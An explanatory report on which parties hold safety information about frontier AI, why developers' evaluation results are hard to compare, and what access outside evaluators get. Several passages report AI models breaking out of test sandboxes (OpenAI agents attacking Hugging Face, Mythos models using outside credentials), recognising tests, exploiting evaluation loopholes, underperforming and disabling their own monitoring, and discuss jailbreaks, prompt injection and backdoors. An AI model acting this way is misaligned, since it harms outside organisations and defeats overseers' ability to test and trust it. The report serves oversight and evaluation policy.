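# Who holds safety data on frontier AI: developers, cloud providers and regulators

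## What safety information exists about frontier AI, and who holds it?

Safety information about frontier AI consists of records that could help someone judge how dangerous the most capable AI models are: test results, activity logs, risk assessments, records of computing use and accounts of things that went wrong. Companies create nearly all of it. The developers that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the largest share. Cloud providers, which rent out computing in their data centres, hold some, as do organisations that an AI system has attacked or harmed. Governments have their own test institutes but depend on the companies for almost all other safety information. Since 2025, several jurisdictions have required developers to hand over records, but each law covers only some of them and directs them to a different office.

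### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, uses the term in roughly this sense. Laws need a more precise definition, usually based on the amount of computing used in training. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, so developers spread a run over tens of thousands of chips, which they own or rent.

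An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One example is ExploitGym, a set of tasks that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy helped develop. It tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of 898 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 15. Developers run many evaluations before releasing a model and publish selected results in a system card, the document that describes the model's evaluations and safeguards.

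Developers also use their models internally, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the internal model can differ considerably from the one customers use. Staff researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let a model change code or launch training runs. Models in internal use don't generate the user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage that provide information about released products regardless of what the developer discloses.

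An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, and a near miss is an event that nearly became one. One incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a monitor had stopped them as they tried to leave the test environment, it would have been a near miss, and probably few people outside OpenAI would have heard of it.

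### The records and their holders

Most of the information is in seven kinds of record. Contracts, court orders and official investigations can give more people access to any of them.

| Record | Who creates it | Who else can normally see it | What nobody can learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The developer; sometimes an outside evaluator or a government institute | The public, for the selection in the system card; a few outside testers see more | How many people or agents use the model, for what, and whether it behaves the same way outside the test |
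| Logs of what models and agents did | The developer, for its own services and internal systems; business customers for the products they build | Almost nobody; researchers get old samples or summaries | What happened on machines that the log keeper does not run, and what people did with the output |
| Risk assessments of internal use | The developer | State authorities where a law requires it, in confidential summaries | Whether the underlying tests support the conclusion, and what has changed since |
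| Safeguard tests | The developer and the testers it invites | The public, in outline, through the system card | How often people try to get round the safeguards, and whether a new method would succeed |
| Compute-use records (which chips, how many, how long) | The cloud provider, or the developer in its own data centres | The customer, for its own use; seldom anyone else | Which model the chips trained, or whether they trained one at all |
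| Misuse reports | The developer's security staff, working from its logs | The public, for the cases that the developer selects | How much misuse escaped detection |
| Victims' own system logs | The organisation under attack | Investigators and anyone else the victim chooses | Which model was behind the attack, what task it had, and what its developer knew |

Activity logs are perhaps the richest source of safety information and the hardest to obtain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs, safety incident reports, the data used to refine models and internal evaluation metrics as accessible only to AI companies. Even the companies can have an incomplete view of how their models are used. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered only the company's app at the time and left out businesses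 that use the model through its programming interface.

Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed products, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial use. The low university share may reflect outsiders' lack of data, but academics may also prefer other subjects. The count excludes research that companies have not published. If there is a great deal of it, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know is wider than the published papers suggest.

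As Kwon and Casper read the California and New York laws, the state receives a developer's summary of the risks from using its models internally, but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summary. An official can see that a company considers its internal models safe but cannot check how it reached that judgment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found that it was still unclear which specific facts developers should disclose about these models. It proposed four categories: capabilities, safety mitigations, governance and usage, the last of which cannot be established by laboratory tests.

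Sharing beyond the legal minimum depends on the developer's own policy, which can be noncommittal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one company down because its promises to inform governments used phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The company's policy listed evaluation results and mitigation plans among the information it might share, but only "where appropriate".

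Publishing all safety information would be unwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Safeguard tests are the clearest example. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes adversarial testing as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour. A full record of the successful attempts would show readers how to get round the safeguards themselves. The practical question is therefore which parties outside the company should see a record, and in how much detail.

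### Why one kind of record is not enough

Claude Mythos Preview's score of 157 out of 898 matters to anyone who defends computer networks, but it does not show how many people have access to the model, whether they can switch off its safeguards, or what they ask it to do. Test results alone also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In the Hugging Face case, the ExploitGym score did not cover the behaviour that alarmed people, a break-in at another company, because the benchmark only measures success against its own set of flaws.

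Computing records have a different weakness. They show a cloud provider how many chips a customer used and for how long, but a thousand chips running for a month could train a language model, simulate the weather or answer the public's questions with an existing model, and the bill might look much the same. Knowing that a large training run took place helps, because large runs tend to produce capable models, but it helps less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing each time it answers. A provider's record of the initial run would miss those improvements.

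Incident reports lack a denominator. Suppose a developer reports three cases in which an agent switched off its own monitoring. Over three thousand sessions that would be a serious failure rate, and over three hundred million it would be a rare fault. The three cases are also only the ones that somebody noticed. If *r* is the number of reported cases, *d* the share of cases that the monitoring catches and *N* the number of sessions, then the true rate is roughly

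*r* / (*d* × *N*)

With three reports, monitoring that catches one case in fifty and three million sessions, the estimate is 150 cases, or one in 20,000 sessions. Each term comes from a different record. The incident reports supply *r*, tests of the monitoring supply *d*, and the activity logs supply *N*. Someone who has only the first cannot even say whether the problem is common. (The estimate is still rough with all three, because the cases that slip past a monitor in real use may be just the kind that its testers did not think of.)

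Collecting more reports does not solve this. The register ai-incidents.eu opened in October 2026 with 25,824 records from seven international collections, but several records can describe the same event, as Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* notes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media reports as an early warning rather than a complete measure of harm, because press attention varies by topic and over time. If reports of AI fraud double, the cause could be more fraud or more journalists looking for it.

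### How the concern arose

The complaint that governments cannot see what developers see is older than the present laws. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld computing and design details that labs had usually published until then, citing competition and safety. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone took this as a sign that public information was growing scarcer just as the models became more important. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, the week three leading labs pledged to give the UK government early access to their models.

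The paper argued that access to models alone would not give the government enough foresight. Officials lacked the skills to run some of the developers' tests, and they could learn only some of what was relevant from using a finished model, and only late. The paper proposed a voluntary pilot in which labs would send a "training run report" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit. The report would list every evaluation of the model with its results and give details of the computing: total FLOP, hours of chip time, number and type of chips, and the location and owner of the data centre. Labs would ideally send a first version at least a month before training began, and fuller versions during training and before and after release. A policy manager and two subject experts could run the whole programme.

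The scheme was attractive because it put evaluation results alongside computing figures, so officials could see how one changed with the other and plan for the next model. Its weakness, seen from 2026, is that the developer supplied both. The plan did not require checking the computing figures against the cloud provider's records, and the report did not cover incidents.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has ten co-authors from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. They observed that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, with no near misses and comparatively little on larger-scale risks. They gave three goals for a better reporting system. The first was to let developers, officials and independent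 experts know when and how AI systems fail. The second was to improve industry practice, since companies can learn from one another's failures, and a company has more reason to test carefully if outsiders will read the results. The third was to give regulators visibility, because they cannot choose sensible rules for a technology they cannot observe. The paper cites the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which left out foundation models (the general-purpose models at issue here), as an example of officials being caught off guard.

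These goals require sharing information with different readers, so the framework of Kolt and colleagues divides the records by recipient. The division is meant to protect trade secrets while still allowing warnings to be shared. Only governments would receive details of training, including the hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations. Evaluation results, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own records.

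The second goal is the most open to doubt. Kolt and colleagues concede that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, a worry Mulani and Whittlestone had also raised. If the effect is strong, a reporting rule could leave fewer records than before. Both papers suggest legal protection for companies that report, but neither has evidence of how large the deterrent effect would be. The institutions they addressed have also changed. The US AI Safety Institute, which Kolt and colleagues wanted as a main recipient of reports, has since changed its name twice and is now CAISSI.

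By the summer of 2026, debate had shifted from whether developers disclose enough to whether anyone can check what they disclose. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August editorial in *Science*, Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from evaluations of unreleased models and from containment experiments remain largely within the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the labs for reporting this but argued that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

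"Discovered" is slightly too strong if taken literally, because an organisation under attack may find traces of the intruder in its own logs. But it cannot find there the test that the intruder came from or the instructions it was following, and the editorial is hard to fault on that point. Thorsten Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, also knows the arrangement closely, because he played a leading part in developing ExploitGym, the test in progress when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the Max Planck Society, the companies run that test themselves, in coordination with its developers.

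In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, published in the same month, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) objected to AI labs checking their own work. In October, about 300 experts from 27 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for independent checks of new models and an official duty to report AI systems that get out of control. They wrote that voluntary commitments like those President Trump had agreed with technology companies were not enough, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Forscher international fordern strengere Regulierung von KI*.

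## Why is it hard to compare evaluation results from different developers?

Outsiders see more of developers' evaluation results than of most other safety records, but they can seldom use the published results to tell whose model is more dangerous. Developers choose their own tests and run them under their own conditions, so two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. System cards often leave out some of those conditions.

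### What has to match

Results from two developers are comparable only if both used the same version of the test. In 2025 OpenAI gave o1 and o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI asked for the single correct option in each question, and both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at the task than o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later asked the same models to pick out every correct option, a much harder task, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that the models may have tied only because they had reached the ceiling of the easier format.

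The model version also has to match. Developers test several versions of a model before release and keep updating it afterwards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, and that readers should generally not compare them with scores in earlier cards.

Tools and computing budget affect what a model can do during a test. A model with a terminal and a debugger can attempt attacks that it could otherwise only describe in text, and a model allowed to reason for an hour will usually do better than one that must answer in a minute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the cost alongside many of its capability scores. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Safety scores should also be reported with costs,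 since an attacker with more money can buy more reasoning.

Developers may also grade answers differently. A human expert, a second AI model and an automatic check may disagree about whether an answer is correct, and a test may or may not give partial credit. Developers can also make mistakes when setting up a test. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

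The number of attempts and the state of the safeguards can move a score further than any of these. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing any given hacking task, and each attempt is independent of the last. If the developer allows *n* attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^*n*

If a filter in front of the model blocks nine in ten attempts at random, the chance of success per attempt falls from 20% to 2%.

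| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| Filter on | 2% | 10% | 18% |

All six cells show results for the same model. If one company published the 18% figure and another published the 20% figure, their models would look about equally capable, although the 18% came from ten attempts with a filter and the 20% from one attempt without it.

Readers cannot convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without the results for each task, which system cards rarely contain. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt would score 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten. A model with a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest would also score 20% with one attempt, but only about 50% with ten.

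Both ways of counting are used, sometimes within one document. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reported an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber tests, and on another reported that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI's card gives a worst-case figure, in which the model passes only if it withstands every one of *n* attempts. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to redirect an agent, the card gives an average per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four percentage points would raise the model's chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts from about 2% to about 81%.

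Even when evaluations use identical settings, their results may not be comparable, because models differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models before it to voice suspicion that it was being evaluated. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour, and the percentages do not separate the two.

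### Two developers on the same risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a lot about cyberattacks, so the topic is a fair test of how much a careful reader can compare. The OpenAI scores below come from *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express, and the Anthropic scores come from Help Net Security.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
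|---|---|---|
| Test | ExploitBench | CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's own test |
| Task | Turn a known software flaw into a working attack | Find a flaw that somebody has already published, out of 1,829 |
| Score | 100% | 89.6% |
| Company's comparison model | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 81.3% |
| Safeguards in the test | Production safeguards off | Off for Opus 5.5; Mythos normally has looser safeguards than the public version |
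| What ordinary customers get | A version that refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks | Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with filters that block penetration testing and exploit writing |

Each column of the table helps track progress within one company, but comparing columns does not show which model is better at hacking, because finding a flaw and exploiting one are different skills.

Similar names can make scores look more comparable than they are. ExploitBench sets much the same task as ExploitGym, the benchmark in use during the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 13% of ExploitGym's flaws, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. Some of that gap may be due to progress between the two models, but much of it probably comes from differences between the tests. Even a perfect score does not mean that a model can break into any system. On Irregular's FrontierCyber,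 which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

Biology results are even harder to compare, because Anthropic's estimates of working days saved can't be converted into scores on OpenAI's tests. Anthropic had expert teams work with Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5, according to results quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so a better interface might have raised the result. OpenAI sorts its biological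 tests by the risk levels in its safety framework. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the "High" tests and slightly better on the "Critical" ones.

Developers' evaluations may also differ in scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reported that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritized biological risks and did not cover chemical ones, whereas OpenAI assesses the two together.

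Developers' overall verdicts on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold are also hard to compare, because each company wrote its own thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, CB-2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it examined below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complained that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders have little to check when a developer says its model is below the threshold.

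### Results before and after safeguards

What an evaluation score measures depends on which safeguards were active during the test. A model that fails to help with 95% of requests about chemical weapons may know little chemistry, or it may know a great deal and refuse. In the first case, the danger could come with the next, more knowledgeable model, while in the second, the current model could become dangerous as soon as somebody finds a reliable jailbreak or steals it.

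*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, argues that developers should publish evaluations of their models both before and after safety mitigations. It found that most companies reported only one of the two. OpenAI had published both for o1 but, at that point, neither for o3 as used in its Deep Research product. Anthropic had reported dangerous capabilities using "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term or testing the safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, as did Alibaba's basic results for Qwen-2.5. Meta said in one sentence that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the list shows where reporting started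 and is not a current ranking.

The same team tried the method on four models. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the safety filters, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%. o1 would therefore be grouped with GPT-4o if only knowledge were tested, and with the two weaker models if only refusals were tested. The team had no access to models without safeguards and calls its risk thresholds arbitrary, so the results demonstrate the method but do not establish how dangerous any of the four models was.

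Sorting results into pre-mitigation and post-mitigation is no longer quite enough, because a developer can test a helpful-only model, a model that refuses but has no outside filters, or the complete product. OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra are of the second kind. They leave out the classifiers that screen conversations in production, and OpenAI says they measure only one layer of its protection. A reader who took "without production safeguards" to mean "pre-mitigation" would underestimate what the unguarded model might do.

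A product's test results can also depend on its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of a single model. When Fable 5.2, the public product, blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a test of Fable 5.2 may partly be a test of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1. It considers the new safeguards just as robust, and fewer false alarms would explain the drop. Still, Fable's score on a cyber test could rise between those versions simply because the filter blocked less of the test.

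Bowen and colleagues also want government AI security institutes to run their own tests on models without safeguards. Some outside evaluators already see results that the public does not.

### Missing results

Developers publish comparable results on capability, where they want customers to compare models, but they do so less often on safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, looked at seven prominent models and found that almost all their developers reported scores on the standard capability benchmarks. Most scores were missing for the nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour it checked, which included tests of hacking skill, dangerous knowledge, bias and resistance to harmful requests. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had one for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test.

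A model with an empty entry may still have been tested. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal evaluations and adversarial tests but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. Some of the nine tests were also several years old, and a developer might have had good reason to prefer a harder one. Without shared benchmarks, the public cannot compare two companies directly. Confidential reports to the AI Office may contain more, but researchers and customers cannot read them. The Stanford HAI report also found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers' disclosure, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025.

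When developers run different tests, readers can compare the companies' practices instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, institute staff used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

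| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | D- |

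The grades depend heavily on what each company chose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could mean that it runs few dangerous-capability tests or that it does not publish them. Only five companies answered the questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute gave graders background on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western publication habits. The results don't divide neatly by country, since a French company came last and an American company was among the three that failed.

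The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and some of its indicators reflect that. For example, companies can earn credit under "information sharing" for endorsing an October 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still publish excellent test results. Because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual marks are confidential, readers cannot remove the indicators they disagree with and recalculate the grade. These problems probably don't account for the large gap between the top three companies and the rest, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is meaningless.

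### Common reporting formats

Developers that run different tests could still describe them in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria include most of the conditions described above: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the grading method and how human experts perform. They also include stating in advance what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The checklist covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a clear report of a useless test could score well.

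Human comparisons are a good example of what a missing detail can hide. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model turned out to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the other three. (Their own comparison was slightly uneven, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.)

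Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, checked that report along with those for o3 and Claude Opus 4. Of 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation (the prompts, tools and other techniques used to draw out a model's best performance) or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. They had picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. All three reports predate the standard, so the study provides a baseline and doesn't measure how many developers have adopted it.

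Governments are also developing guidance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, the setting it is meant to inform, and its methods, metrics and datasets. The document is part of a series with contributions from the AI Office and from France's and Singapore's AI safety institutes. Developers are not required to follow this guidance.

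A shared data schema would go further than a checklist by fixing the fields of a file, so that software could compare thousands of results and flag those with different settings. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from UK AISI, already logs each run's model, settings and the outcome of every task. A common file format makes results easy to compare once developers release the files, but it doesn't give them a reason to release them.

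Some details should also stay out of public files. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts evaluation information into three levels: high-level findings and public benchmark results are shared with everyone, in-depth methods are shared with trusted networks, and specific model vulnerabilities stay private. This is sensible for biological weapons, but it puts much of what a reader needs to compare results in the second level. STREAM partly addresses this by having the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

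The main objection to uniform tests is that any fixed test soon goes out of date and that developers can train for it. Tests do go out of date. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because nearly every recent model scored close to the maximum. Training for the test is also a real risk. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried out several variants of a model to do well on particular capability benchmarks. If a regulator fixed its list of tests in 2026, nearly every model might score so high by 2027 that the results would no longer be useful.

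This counts against fixed tests much more than against fixed reporting, because a developer can change its questions every month and still state the number of attempts and the safeguards in force. Developers can also keep the tests fresh. OpenAI built an internal benchmark from software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cut-off of 30 April, so the model could not have learned about those disclosures in training. For its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI took half from an attacking model that it had kept out of the training data. When a test changes, a developer can preserve the comparison over time by running an older model on the new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws. To compare companies, both would also have to run the same fresh questions, and somebody other than the two developers would have to write them and keep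 them secret until the day of the test.

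## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence. Several organisations already do such testing. The developer nearly always decides what the evaluator may see and for how long, and it usually has some say over what the evaluator publishes. The terms vary widely. Some evaluators get a few days with a model before release. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses frontier models, have had company hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

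### Levels of access

A developer can grant an evaluator access to the model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately because a company may provide one generously while restricting another.

Anyone with an account can test the public product, but only after release and with its safeguards on. A developer can give evaluators more access by letting them test the model before release, switching off its filters or supplying a helpful-only version, which never refuses. If that version still fails at a task, it probably lacks the ability, provided the evaluator prompted it well.

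The developer can also let evaluators read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This helps them distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that is performing below its ability, and it sometimes reveals dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer.

Charnock and colleagues still class all of this as "black-box" access, since the evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. The weakness of black-box testing is that it can miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent test runs all miss it is

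(1 − *p*)^*n*

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs, and still a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000. It would appear about 100 times a day in a product that handles a million sessions a day.

"Grey-box" access gives an evaluator a partial view of the inside of a model. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next word was under the model. It can use them to calculate the probability of a particular short answer without waiting for the model to produce it. This helps less with a long plan, which a model could word in countless ways. The evaluator may also be allowed to fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses, which can bring out abilities that prompting missed.

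An evaluator with "white-box" access can examine and change the model's internal activity and train the model towards any objective. This lets the evaluator look for internal signs of deception and find abilities that questioning alone would not reveal. Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. Log-probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and white-box access could in some circumstances expose the model itself.

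Companies can also share information in three grades. For internal evaluations, the lowest grade is an assurance, such as the statement OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. The middle grade is an explanation of the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the highest is the complete reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues apply the same grades to training data, safeguards and the settings of the deployed product, and combine them with model access into three levels.

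| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | When the level might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | The model has at least the abilities and weaknesses that testing found | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A better-supported estimate of how capable the model could be, and where its safeguards are weak | A release with a large gain in ability |
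| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | The most accurate assessment of risk that current methods allow | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels interpret a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that is. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. (Confusingly, "best practice" is the lowest of the three.)

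One kind of access does not replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from the outside, even for someone who has the full training data. Detailed documentation helps evaluators little if they have no time to read it.

### Levels of assurance

The access levels describe what a developer gives evaluators, but readers also need to know how far to trust an evaluation's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Besides examining models and documents, auditors would interview staff and review governance records and how a company divides its computing between projects.

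An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system over a limited period and relies heavily on information from the company, so its conclusions are about the system as the company presented it. The paper places the best current practice at this level and recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less of it on the company's word and judge the company as a whole, including its internal use of models. The paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

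AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out that the company deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so every published assessment of a frontier developer still rests partly on the assumption that the company was honest.

Extensive access therefore does not guarantee assurance. If a developer gave an evaluator complete white-box access to a harmless model and then released a different one, it would have provided AL3 access but almost no assurance. Even an honest audit goes out of date, sometimes within days, when the developer changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Several of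 its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the spread of auditing, but they are also among the few people who have tried it.

### Days instead of weeks

Most evaluators work under tighter limits than either scheme recommends. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that in a week or two, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

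In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some testers said they now had days with a model where they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and a cap on requests stopped them from running large evaluations before the release date. If the cap were 2,000 runs a day, the 30,000 runs needed for a reasonable chance of catching a one-in-10,000 behaviour would take 15 days. An evaluator with five days could complete only 10,000.

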